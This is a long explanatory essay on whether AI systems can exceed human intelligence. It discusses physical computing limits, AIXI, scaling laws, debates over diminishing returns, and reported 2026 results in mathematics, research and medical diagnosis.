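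AI's recent successes do not directly contradict van Rooij and colleagues, whose theorem is about resembling people. They expect even impressive systems to be "wrong in exponentially many situations" when judged by human-likeness, and a correct proof need not look like something a person would write. For the same reason, a repaired version of their theorem would not rule out machines that surpass people, as chess engines do without playing like them. They also extend their conclusion to separate abilities such as reasoning and problem-solving, which is harder to reconcile with machines that solve open problems in mathematics.

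### Why the human level is not special

If these arguments fail, a machine could in principle match a person. The case that it could go further starts from the fact that brains had to fit inside animals. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of the birth canal, which limited the size of human brains because it cannot widen much without making it harder to walk upright. MIRI is not a neutral source, since it expects superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to cause human extinction, but this part of its argument doesn't depend on that view.

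Brains also had to run on the food our ancestors could find. A human brain uses about a fifth of a resting body's energy, whereas a data centre can draw as much power as its owner can buy. Signals in the brain are also far slower than those in a computer. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, without particularly favouring skill at proving theorems, and has had little time to improve a species as young as ours.

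None of these constraints limits intelligence itself. It would be a strange coincidence if the most capable mind anyone could build were about as capable as the human brain, whose size was limited by the birth canal. MIRI also points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from scratch and within three days played better than any person, without seeing a human game.

This is a strong argument against a ceiling exactly at the human level, but a much weaker one for any particular margin above it, because removing a constraint doesn't guarantee a better mind. Elephants, for example, have more neurons than people but aren't more intelligent.

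Progress could also slow near the human level because today's models learn largely from human writing, and a system that learns by imitation may eventually have nobody better to imitate. Genewein and colleagues think that getting from AGI to ASI will probably require data beyond what people have produced. AlphaGo Zero created its own data by playing against itself, and in mathematics a proof checker can confirm an answer that no person has found. A similar source of feedback is harder to imagine for diplomacy, where results take years to appear and people disagree about what counts as success.

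Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if groups of AI systems count. That seems right for groups, since an operator with one human-level system could run thousands of copies. It is less certain for a single system in a field where nobody can easily check its work.

### The physical ceilings

Physics does limit what any machine can do. No signal can travel faster than light, for example, which restricts the size of a machine whose parts have to work closely together. A human brain is about 15 centimetres across, so the fastest nerve fibres, at 100 metres per second, carry a signal across it in 1.5 milliseconds. In that time light travels

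in a vacuum: 300,000 km/s × 0.0015 s = 450 km

in an optical fibre: 200,000 km/s × 0.0015 s = 300 km

A machine slightly wider than Belgium could therefore send a signal from one side to the other at least as quickly as a brain does. Many nerve fibres are slower than this comparison assumes. At 10 metres per second, a signal takes 15 milliseconds to cross the brain, and a machine with the same delay could be 3,000 kilometres wide.

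But these sizes apply only to a machine that thinks at the speed of a brain. If it performed each step 10,000 times as fast, a 1.5-millisecond delay would hold it up as much as a 15-second delay would hold up a brain. To keep the delay in proportion, the 300-kilometre machine would have to shrink to 30 metres. At ten million times the speed, it would have to fit within 3 centimetres. So a machine can be both enormous and extremely fast only on work that divides into parts that rarely need to communicate.

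Hans-Joachim Bremermann calculated in 1962 how fast matter could process information. The limit for each kilogram is the square of the speed of light, c, divided by Planck's constant, h, which links energy to frequency in quantum physics:

c² / h = (3 × 10^8)² / (6.6 × 10^−34) ≈ 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second

No practical machine will come close to this rate, because a computer would have to use its entire mass as energy, equivalent to about 20 megatons of TNT per kilogram.

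The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a similar limit on storage. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E, including the energy of its mass, can hold at most 2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. A sphere with a radius of 7 centimetres and the mass of a brain, 1.4 kilograms, can therefore hold at most about 2.5 × 10^42 bits.

The table compares these limits with the brain, using Carlsmith's central estimate of its computing power and Zheng and Meister's estimate of its storage. It also includes Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase information.

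| Ceiling | Limit for a machine | Human brain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal speed (light) | 3 × 10^8 metres per second | 100 metres per second | 3 million |
| Ordinary computing on 20 watts (Landauer) | 10^21 FLOP/s | 10^15 FLOP/s | 1 million |
| Computing by 1.4 kilograms of matter (Bremermann) | 2 × 10^50 bits per second | 10^15 FLOP/s | about 10^35 |
| Storage in a brain-sized sphere (Bekenstein) | 2.5 × 10^42 bits | 5 × 10^14 bits | 5 × 10^27 |

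The ratio of 10^35 is so large that the difference between processing a bit and performing a FLOP hardly matters. The choice of brain estimate matters more for energy. If the brain performs 10^21 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's cautious figure, it would already be at the limit of what ordinary computing can do on 20 watts, and a machine could surpass it only by using more power or a different kind of computing.

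### What more computing cannot solve

These ratios measure capacity, and for some problems even an enormous increase in capacity achieves very little. Suppose a planner has to make a set of yes-or-no choices that together satisfy a long list of conditions, and knows no better method than trying every combination. Each extra choice doubles the work. A computer that checked 10^15 combinations a second could handle 74 choices in a year. A computer with the mass of a brain, running at Bremermann's limit, would have about 10^35 times the capacity but could handle only 191 choices in the same time, about 2.6 times as many.

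Better methods can do far more than faster hardware here, but most computer scientists believe that no method solves every problem of this type efficiently, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. Roughly, P is the set of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, and NP is the set whose answers it can check efficiently. But complexity theorists usually study the hardest cases, and many practical cases are easier. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the theory of computing blog Computational Complexity, observes that AI and other advances already provide most of the practical benefits that people would expect if P equalled NP.

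Researchers may also be wrong about where some of these limits lie. Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of one standard problem grows exponentially with their size. If a refutation is correct, that problem is easier than most experts thought, though it could still be very hard.

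Undecidability is a stricter limit, because no amount of time or computing power removes it. Turing proved that no machine can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually finish. A machine that could do so would settle many open questions in mathematics, including Goldbach's conjecture, which is false only if a program searching for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes eventually finishes. But people can't predict whether every program will finish either, so undecidability gives them no advantage over machines unless Lucas or Penrose was right after all.

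### AIXI, the best possible agent

AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, sets a limit on how well anything can learn and make decisions. It considers every program that could be producing what it observes. It weights these programs as the Legg-Hutter score weights environments, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. It then multiplies each weight by the probability the program assigned to what happened.

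Suppose that AIXI receives a string of ones and zeros, and that only two programs could be producing it. One is 5 bits long and tosses a coin for each digit, while the other is 10 bits long and alternates between one and zero. The coin-tossing program starts with 32 times the weight of the other because it is 5 bits shorter. If the digits do alternate, each one halves the coin-tossing program's relative weight. After 5 digits the two programs have equal weight, and after 15 the alternating program has 1,024 times the weight of the other.

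AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over all the programs according to their weights. It therefore explores only when the information could lead to enough extra reward later to make exploring worthwhile. A specialised system can beat AIXI at a particular task, but no agent earns more reward on average across all computable environments when simpler ones count for more.

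Nobody can build AIXI, because it is uncomputable for the same reasons as the Legg-Hutter score. Researchers have designed computable approximations that improve with more computing, but the simplest ones are far too slow to be practical. In a year, the brain-sized computer at Bremermann's limit could run every program of up to 190 bits (about 24 characters of text) for only one step each.

AIXI also cannot represent a world that contains itself, because it considers only computable worlds and it is not computable. A real machine is part of its world, and people can switch it off or change its memory. Researchers have recently extended the theory to address this.

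Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't provide a recipe for building a combustion engine. They do see a connection with current AI, because training a large model to predict varied text roughly approximates how AIXI learns to predict. This gives some reason to think current methods could achieve a lot, but they call such arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". AIXI shows that a best possible score exists, but not how far below it people are or how close a machine with a given amount of computing could get.

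### Why a distant ceiling proves little

The physical limits are so far above the brain that they would not stop machines from exceeding it by a wide margin. But they don't show that anyone will build such machines, or what those machines could do. Genewein and colleagues point out that it is hard to work out from these limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

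AI developers could run out of money, electricity or good ideas long before they came near Bremermann's limit. Airliners fly at about a millionth of the speed of light, yet they have hardly become faster since the 1960s, because flying faster uses more fuel and makes more noise, and few passengers would pay the extra cost.

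## Does more computing buy more intelligence, and more intelligence better results?

Airliners stopped getting faster when the extra speed was no longer worth its cost. Progress in AI could slow for similar reasons. More computing might add too little capability to justify its cost, or more capability might hardly improve results because something else limits them.

### Scaling laws

Developers track a language model's training by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. For each token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3 means the model gave the right token a probability of about 5 per cent. Developers average the loss over a large amount of text.

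In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, found that loss falls as a power law of the computing used in training. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Researchers call such formulas scaling laws:

loss ∝ computing^(−0.05)

10 times the computing: 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89 of the original loss

1,000 times: about 0.71

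1,000,000 times: about 0.50

Halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing. For a model that starts with a loss of 3, this would raise the probability it gives the right token from about 5 per cent to about 22 per cent.

Developers get these gains only if they enlarge the model and its training data together. Loss also has a floor, because nobody can predict every word a person will write next. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind estimated that the floor for their collection of text was about 1.7.

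A small improvement in prediction can make a large difference to what a system can do. Suppose a task has many steps and one mistake ruins it. A system that makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps, since 0.99^69 is about 0.5. If it makes a mistake on only 0.1 per cent, it has an even chance of finishing 693 steps, so raising its accuracy on each step by 0.9 percentage points lets it finish tasks ten times as long.

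METR's measurements of task length fit this pattern. In 2025, METR found that the length of tasks that leading systems could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or more than tripled each year. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, task length grew roughly as the square root of compute, so returns on computing diminished even though task length grew exponentially over time.

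Genewein and colleagues leave open whether more computing will make capability grow linearly, exponentially or somewhere in between. They note that scaling laws have predicted improvements well over a limited range, but that simple versions sometimes fail.

### Longer reasoning

A developer can also spend more computing on each answer, by letting a model reason for longer or try the same problem many times. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a language model by rewarding it for correct answers. During training, the model learned to write out longer chains of reasoning, and its score on a mathematics competition for strong American school students rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. When DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each question, the score rose to 86.7 per cent, but this used 64 times as much computing per question.

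OpenAI's o3 model showed a similar pattern in December 2024 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that Chollet designed to test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. It scored 75.7 per cent at its cheaper setting and 87.5 per cent when it reasoned with 172 times as much computing. Better training later achieved more than this extra reasoning had. A year after o3's result, a newer OpenAI model scored 90.5 per cent at about one 390th of the cost per task, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test.

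In 2026, developers used very large computing runs for work that smaller ones could not do. Genewein and colleagues mention one in which an OpenAI system found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system. Such results show that heavy spending on computing can be worthwhile, but they do not show how much less a run half the size would have found.

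### Chess and the limits of brute force

Chess programmers have studied for decades how much extra computing improves play. A common rule of thumb is that doubling a program's speed adds 50 to 70 Elo points, with smaller gains for the strongest programs. At 60 Elo points per doubling, a program that runs twice as fast should score about 59 points in 100 games against its slower copy. A program that runs 1,000 times as fast would be about 600 Elo points stronger and should score 97.

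The gains are small because the number of possible continuations grows so quickly. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a program that checks every line of play needs 35 times as much computing to look one move further ahead, counting each player's turn as a move. A thousandfold increase in computing lets it look only two moves further. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, so the same increase adds little more than one move.

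Programs therefore need to ignore most lines of play. A method called alpha-beta pruning skips any line that cannot affect the choice of move, and at best it doubles how far ahead a chess program can look. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, used a neural network to choose which moves to examine. In a 2018 match it examined about 60,000 positions a second and beat Stockfish, a leading conventional program that examined about 60 million. AlphaZero did far more arithmetic on each position, so it used at least as much computing as Stockfish, but it used it to evaluate positions better instead of searching more of them.

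*We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* (Am I Stronger Yet?) suggests that chess falls between tasks that suit people and tasks that suit computers. Human brains are reasonably good at its strategic patterns, but a player also benefits from exploring thousands of lines of play, which suits computers. This would explain why machines overtook people much later in chess than in multiplication.

### Do returns diminish too fast?

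The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that self-improving AI is unlikely to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people in a short time. In one of Bostrom's models of such growth, a system's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9, and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad compares this with a 1960 model that projected an infinite number of people by 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and demographers now expect the population to level off.

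Thorstad argues that exponential growth in computing has led at best to linear growth in performance. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found this pattern in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the search for oil. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which Thorstad expects many readers to find implausible.

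Thorstad is right that intelligence does not grow in proportion to transistors. But because Elo is a logarithmic scale, linear growth in a rating means exponential growth in the ratio of points won to points lost. Every 60 points multiplies the stronger player's ratio by about 1.4. He also invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that had grown exponentially. METR's task lengths, published a year after his paper, are a good candidate.

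Thorstad's argument about research is harder to answer. He argues that the easiest discoveries are made first, as the easiest fish in a pond are caught first, so later ones take more work. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 new drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s the same amount led to fewer than one. Semiconductor research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors every two years only by spending vastly more. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

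But diminishing returns need not stop growth from accelerating if the number of researchers also grows. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on making AI more efficient. When they double its efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If the next doubling takes less than twice as much work, it will arrive sooner than the last one did, and if it takes more than twice as much, it will arrive later. Thorstad's own figures for semiconductors allow a rough calculation. In 43 years there were about 21.5 doublings, and the work needed for each rose 18-fold:

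18^(1/21.5) ≈ 1.14

Each doubling therefore took about 14 per cent more work than the one before, far below the 100 per cent at which growth would stop accelerating. Nobody knows whether AI research will get harder more quickly than chip research did. The calculation also assumes that progress depends only on research effort, but chipmakers also need new factories.

Bottlenecks of that kind are Thorstad's best argument against a very fast explosion. If nine-tenths of a process can run faster and the rest cannot, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast. A single slow step, such as building a power station, could delay everything that depends on it. But a tenfold speedup would still be enormous by ordinary standards. *Rebooting the singularity*, a draft paper that defends the singularity hypothesis against recent critics, defines the singularity as a period of rapid technological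 progress after AI systems begin to contribute to AI research. Such progress would not require infinite growth or a system thousands of times as intelligent as a person.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Even if more computing produces more capability, more capability may not bring better results. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei suggests treating intelligence as economists treat labour or land. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so more pilots won't help if it has run out of planes. He proposes asking, for any task, how much being smarter would help, and how soon. He calls this the marginal return to intelligence.

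Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells AI systems, but he rejects the idea that a superior intelligence would transform the world within days. He lists five things that could limit it:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. A superintelligence might do little better until someone built a larger accelerator.
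- **Complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- **People.** Laws, habits and institutions restrict what anyone may do. Clinical trials, for example, have to follow rules that protect patients.
- **Physical laws.** Chips, for example, can hold only so many transistors.

Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen with time. An intelligent system could design the larger accelerator, or find a way to learn from cells in a dish what we can now learn only from live animals. So extra intelligence could help little with a given task this year but a lot in ten years.

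His main example of a high return is biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. As evidence, he points out that a few people make many of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Scientists also knew of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, for about 25 years before anyone realised it could be used to edit genes.

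The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. An idea can seem obvious in hindsight, and biologists spent part of those 25 years doing experiments to find out what CRISPR was for. A more intelligent researcher might have saved much of that time, but probably not all of it.

Other readers think Amodei is too cautious. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, one critic objects that Amodei imagines millions of AI systems only slightly smarter than the best people, and gives no reason why progress should stop there. Amodei partly answers this in his essay. He expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks the effect will be smaller than people imagine, because other factors will limit what extra intelligence can do. Those limits are a reason to expect the world to change more slowly, but they don't show that the systems themselves will stop improving.

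### Chollet and the environment

In a 2017 essay, Chollet argued that an intelligence explosion is impossible because intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Crivello quotes his claim that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck". Most of what people can do comes from a civilisation's books, tools and institutions. Children who grow up without human company may never learn to speak. On this view, a superhuman brain in the same surroundings would achieve little more than an ordinary one.

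Chollet also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over every possible problem. He concludes that there is no general intelligence, only intelligence specialised for particular problems, such as those of living as an octopus or as a human.

Yudkowsky answers this in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The theorem counts every possible world equally, including worlds where the past has no connection with the future, and people don't live in one of those. He illustrates this with a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next toss a probability of heads equal to

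(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 151/227, or about two-thirds. The rule works for a coin with any fixed bias, and if the coin is fair, it does hardly worse than guessing. A person is more general still, because they would also notice if the coin strictly alternated. Some methods therefore work better than others across a wide range of real-world problems. People, for example, have worked even on the Moon, which an octopus could not do.

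This seems to fully answer the argument from the theorem, but the argument about the environment is more serious. Human brains have changed little in the last ten thousand years, while human abilities have grown enormously, so culture must explain most of the growth. Yudkowsky replies that human civilisation taught itself without an outside teacher, and that AlphaGo Zero did the same in Go. But AlphaGo Zero could learn by playing millions of games inside a computer, while a system learning medicine would need patients.

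The more practical reply is that an AI system can start with a culture, because developers train models on much of what people have written and connect them to the software people use. Such a system still has to wait for experiments, so Chollet's argument is close to Amodei's.

### Are people already near the ceiling?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people should be concerned more with power than with intelligence. They think that people owe their abilities more to technology than to biology, and will use AI to increase them further. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with its help. In a 2025 guide to their essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they add that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design.

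They also expect AI to far surpass people at only relatively few real-world tasks. Chess is one of them, because it rewards fast calculation. In many other areas, they believe trained people are already close to the "irreducible error", the mistakes that remain because events are partly random. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

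*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, disputes both parts of the argument. It objects that comparing AI with "people plus AI" credits people with every improvement in the machine. In chess, Kasparov promoted teams of a person and a computer, and for years they beat computers playing alone. But according to the essay, the human partner no longer added anything by about 2013. The essay also argues that the most powerful people may not be the most intelligent, but they can hire intelligent people, and an AI system could do the same.

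The essay also gives examples of human limits that turned out to be reducible. Predictions of protein structure had levelled off at about 40 per cent accuracy before AlphaFold, an AI system from DeepMind, raised it to about 90 per cent. Protein folding was one of the areas in which Thompson and colleagues found linear gains from computing, and a better method changed that trend.

The evidence on the two predictions is less clear. The essay cites figures from the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models had overtaken the median member of the public but were still about 20 per cent behind "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. On the institute's trend line, the models would match superforecasters in mid-2027. That would still be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not do meaningfully better than the best people.

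On persuasion, the essay cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than people in most one-to-one debates. But agreeing with an argument in a debate requires no sacrifice, and the prediction was about people acting against their own interests. The essay also mentions suicides linked to chatbots. These deaths are evidence that chatbots can cause grave harm, but they don't show whether AI is more persuasive than a trained person.

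Scott Alexander, a writer who helped produce the forecast *AI 2027*, objected that there is no reason evolution would have made people as good as possible at forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their guide that biology does not fix the best level of human performance, which rises with better data, training and tools. They believe forecasting needs only simple calculations, so a well-trained team can already extract almost all the information in the data. That may be true of elections, where forecasters have only a few polls and past results, but it is harder to believe of questions whose evidence is scattered across millions of documents that no team could read.

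### Missing data

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, explain why even an unlimited amount of data may not answer a question. Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski are economists who study what a researcher can conclude when part of the data is missing. Their example is an American election poll from May 2024, in which 54.4 per cent of respondents supported Donald Trump. Only about 1.3 per cent of the people contacted had answered. If we assume nothing about the others, Trump's support could be anywhere between these limits:

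lowest (no non-respondent supports him): 0.544 × 0.013 ≈ 0.007

highest (every non-respondent does): 0.007 + 0.987 = 0.994

The poll alone therefore shows only that his support was between 0.7 and 99.4 per cent. Contacting a hundred times as many people would not narrow this range if the same share answered.

Pollsters avoid the problem by adjusting for age, education and so on, then assuming that people who don't answer resemble those who do. This gives a precise figure that may be wrong. A weaker assumption gives a more believable range. For example, if support among non-respondents differs from 54.4 per cent by at most five points, the true figure lies between about 49.5 and 59.3 per cent.

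Medicine has the same difficulty, because nobody can observe how a patient would have fared under a different treatment. Dominitz and Manski found that machine-learning researchers usually fill such gaps by assuming that the missing cases resemble the observed ones. They conclude that current kinds of AI will not surpass people at finding better assumptions.

That conclusion goes further than Dominitz and Manski's evidence, which is mostly about how researchers handle gaps in their datasets. A language model can also read Manski's work and apply his methods, and the paper does not test how well it would do this. They accept that other types of data can help, such as a follow-up study of people who ignored the poll. A more capable system might be better at devising and running such studies. Dominitz and Manski also allow that some future AI could find an approach nobody can now imagine.

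Their argument does show that intelligence cannot replace missing information. But missing information affects people and machines equally, so it limits how far a machine could get ahead and does not protect any advantage people have.

### Chaos and hurricanes

Weather forecasters face a different problem, because small errors in their measurements grow. Suppose that errors double every two days and that someone invents instruments 1,000 times as accurate. The starting error is then 1,000 times smaller, and it takes about ten doublings to grow back to its old size:

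log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 doublings

10 doublings × 2 days = 20 extra days

Another thousandfold improvement would add only 20 more days. In the real atmosphere the gain would be smaller, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms can double within hours. Meteorologists usually put the limit for detailed daily forecasts at about two weeks.

But forecasters had not reached that limit. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its model could forecast storms' paths more than a day further ahead than a leading conventional model, with the same accuracy. The model's path forecasts for that year's Atlantic season were also better than the center's official ones.

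A gain of this size is consistent with how errors grow in a chaotic system. If errors double every two days, a forecaster gains a day by making the starting error about 30 per cent smaller. A system that learned from past weather could therefore remove some of the error that earlier models left. This is no reason to expect useful hurricane forecasts a month ahead, but a small gain can still be valuable, since an extra day may be enough to evacuate a city.

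### Where extra intelligence should pay

Based on these arguments, a rough rule is that extra intelligence should help most with tasks where a system can test its ideas quickly and cheaply, and least where the necessary information does not exist or the outcome is random.

| Task | Likely return | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems or finding software flaws | A lot | A computer can check many answers within minutes |
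| Inventing laboratory techniques | A lot, but more slowly | Good ideas are scarce, and experiments take time |
| Running a trial of a new drug | A little | Patients' bodies and safety rules set the pace |
| Forecasting the weather three weeks ahead | A little | Small errors grow exponentially |
| Forecasting an election from existing polls | A little | Most people do not answer |
| Calling the toss of a fair coin | None | The known information favours neither side |

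The reasons apply to the tasks as people do them now, so a task can move up the table if the method changes. For example, a pollster who found a way to make everyone answer would get far more accurate results without needing more intelligence to analyse them.

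## Where do machines already outperform people, and by how much?

In results from 2026, AI systems have mostly moved furthest ahead of people in work that a computer can check, such as mathematical proofs, and they still trail people at some work that depends on judgement. The size of their lead is harder to measure because some studies count correct answers, others measure time or cost, and the most famous results have no human score for comparison.

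### Chess and Go

Board games provide the longest record of machines competing with people. In chess, machines spent about ten years near the level of the best humans. Deep Blue lost its first match against Kasparov 4–2 in 1996 and won the rematch 3½–2½ in 1997. Vladimir Kramnik drew a match with the program Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew two matches with other programs in 2003. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, then world champion, 4–2, and leading players largely stopped playing serious matches against computers on equal terms.

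In Go this stage lasted little more than a year. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016. Around New Year 2017 an improved version won all 60 of its fast online games against top professionals. A player with a 95 per cent chance of winning each game would win 60 in a row only about one time in 20, so AlphaGo's chance was probably higher, which by Elo's formula means a lead of more than 500 points.

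Even a lead of that size did not make Go programs unbeatable. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and it found a way to make KataGo lose large groups of stones. Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur, learned the method and used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program. An Elo rating measures results against ordinary opponents, so a highly rated program can still have a weakness that none of them has found.

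Games may also be a poor guide to other work, because every game ends with a clear result and a program can play millions of them for practice. Even with these features in common, machines took about ten years to pass the top players in chess and about one year in Go, so neither figure is a safe prediction for medicine or law.

### Open problems in mathematics

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and many mathematicians considered it the most important unsolved problem in their field. The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and under the hypothesis the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

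According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several checkers accepted every step. Nobody has a version that a person could read. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, reports that Alpöge tried to produce one, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

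Claude worked with Alpöge on the proof. By his account, which MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises, he started with an easier version of the problem and then steered the search towards a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude supplied an important suggestion near the end.

Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem, open since the late 1970s, concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The formulas look almost the same, but a computer can find the determinant of a 30-by-30 table in about 20,000 steps, while the best-known general method for the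 permanent takes tens of billions. The proofs show that no method for the permanent that uses only additions and multiplications can avoid this kind of growth as the tables get larger.

The third result is much shorter, a five-page paper signed by Claude that Anthropic posted in December. It settles the invariant subspace problem, which is whether every transformation of a certain kind, on a space with infinitely many dimensions, must keep some smaller part of the space within itself, as turning a globe keeps its axis in place. The paper constructs a transformation that doesn't, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

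A person could not have written 17 million lines of Lean, so the Riemann proof may have been possible partly because a machine can do more work than a person. The volume of work can't explain the five-page paper, which specialists could have written decades ago if they had had the idea.

None of these results shows by what factor machines outperform people. The Riemann hypothesis remained open for 167 years, but mathematicians did not work on it continuously, so dividing those years by the length of Claude's search would not measure how much faster Claude thinks.

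### Experiments and diagnoses

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with experts more directly, by testing how well each could choose experiments in AI research. It used eight problems on subjects such as selecting the text for training a language model. Human and machine participants described experiments in words, and the same AI programmer carried them all out, so the participants' coding skill made no difference. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. At least two of the 24 recruited experts tried each problem, without AI help in designing experiments, and the best human attempt on each became the standard.

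The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard. Roughly speaking, it needed 17 hours of chip time to reach a result that took the expert 40. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because there were few problems and the ratio varied widely between them. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, about 32 times as much.

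The test disadvantages the models by comparing the average of a model's six attempts with the best result from two or more people, but it also helps them because every problem has a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. The drop could be chance, since there were only four problems, and the experts never had to work without the score.

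The strongest experts were better at telling a real improvement from luck. They measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any gain smaller than that, which Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely did. No component in the experts' submissions, or in 540 of the models' submissions, was new to the research literature.

Models passed the experts quickly on this test. Their efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, and at that rate they go from half an expert's efficiency to twice it in six months. But the quality of their final results, ignoring how much chip time they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, so the same fourfold gain takes nearly two and a half years.

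Microsoft's study of medical diagnosis, published in *Science* in October 2026, shows how much the answer to "how many times better is the machine?" depends on what one counts. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time and the doctors, who could consult reference materials, 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80 per cent of the time and the doctors 47 per cent.

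On the hard cases the system was therefore right 2.3 times as often as the doctors, or wrong about a quarter as often:

correct answers: 83 ÷ 36 ≈ 2.3

errors: 64 ÷ 17 ≈ 3.8

The doctors already got 36 per cent right, so even a perfect system could have been right at most 2.8 times as often, but the ratio of errors has no upper limit. The choice of doctors also matters, because a hospital would usually send such difficult patients to specialists. The study therefore doesn't show that the system is better than a hospital's whole staff. A simulated case also leaves out the physical examination.

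### Software and network security

Large software projects usually have no human team doing the same job for comparison. GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), in the newsletter Engineer's Codex. One engineer, with a team's support, did most of the work with AI agents, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. If that estimate is right, the project was finished about three and a half to seven times as fast, with a larger saving in labour.

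A rewrite also suits AI unusually well, because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do. Engineers can give both the same input and compare the results. This helps explain how Jarred Sumner and Claude could translate Bun in 11 days, and it is a reason not to expect the same speed on a new product whose users don't yet know what they want.

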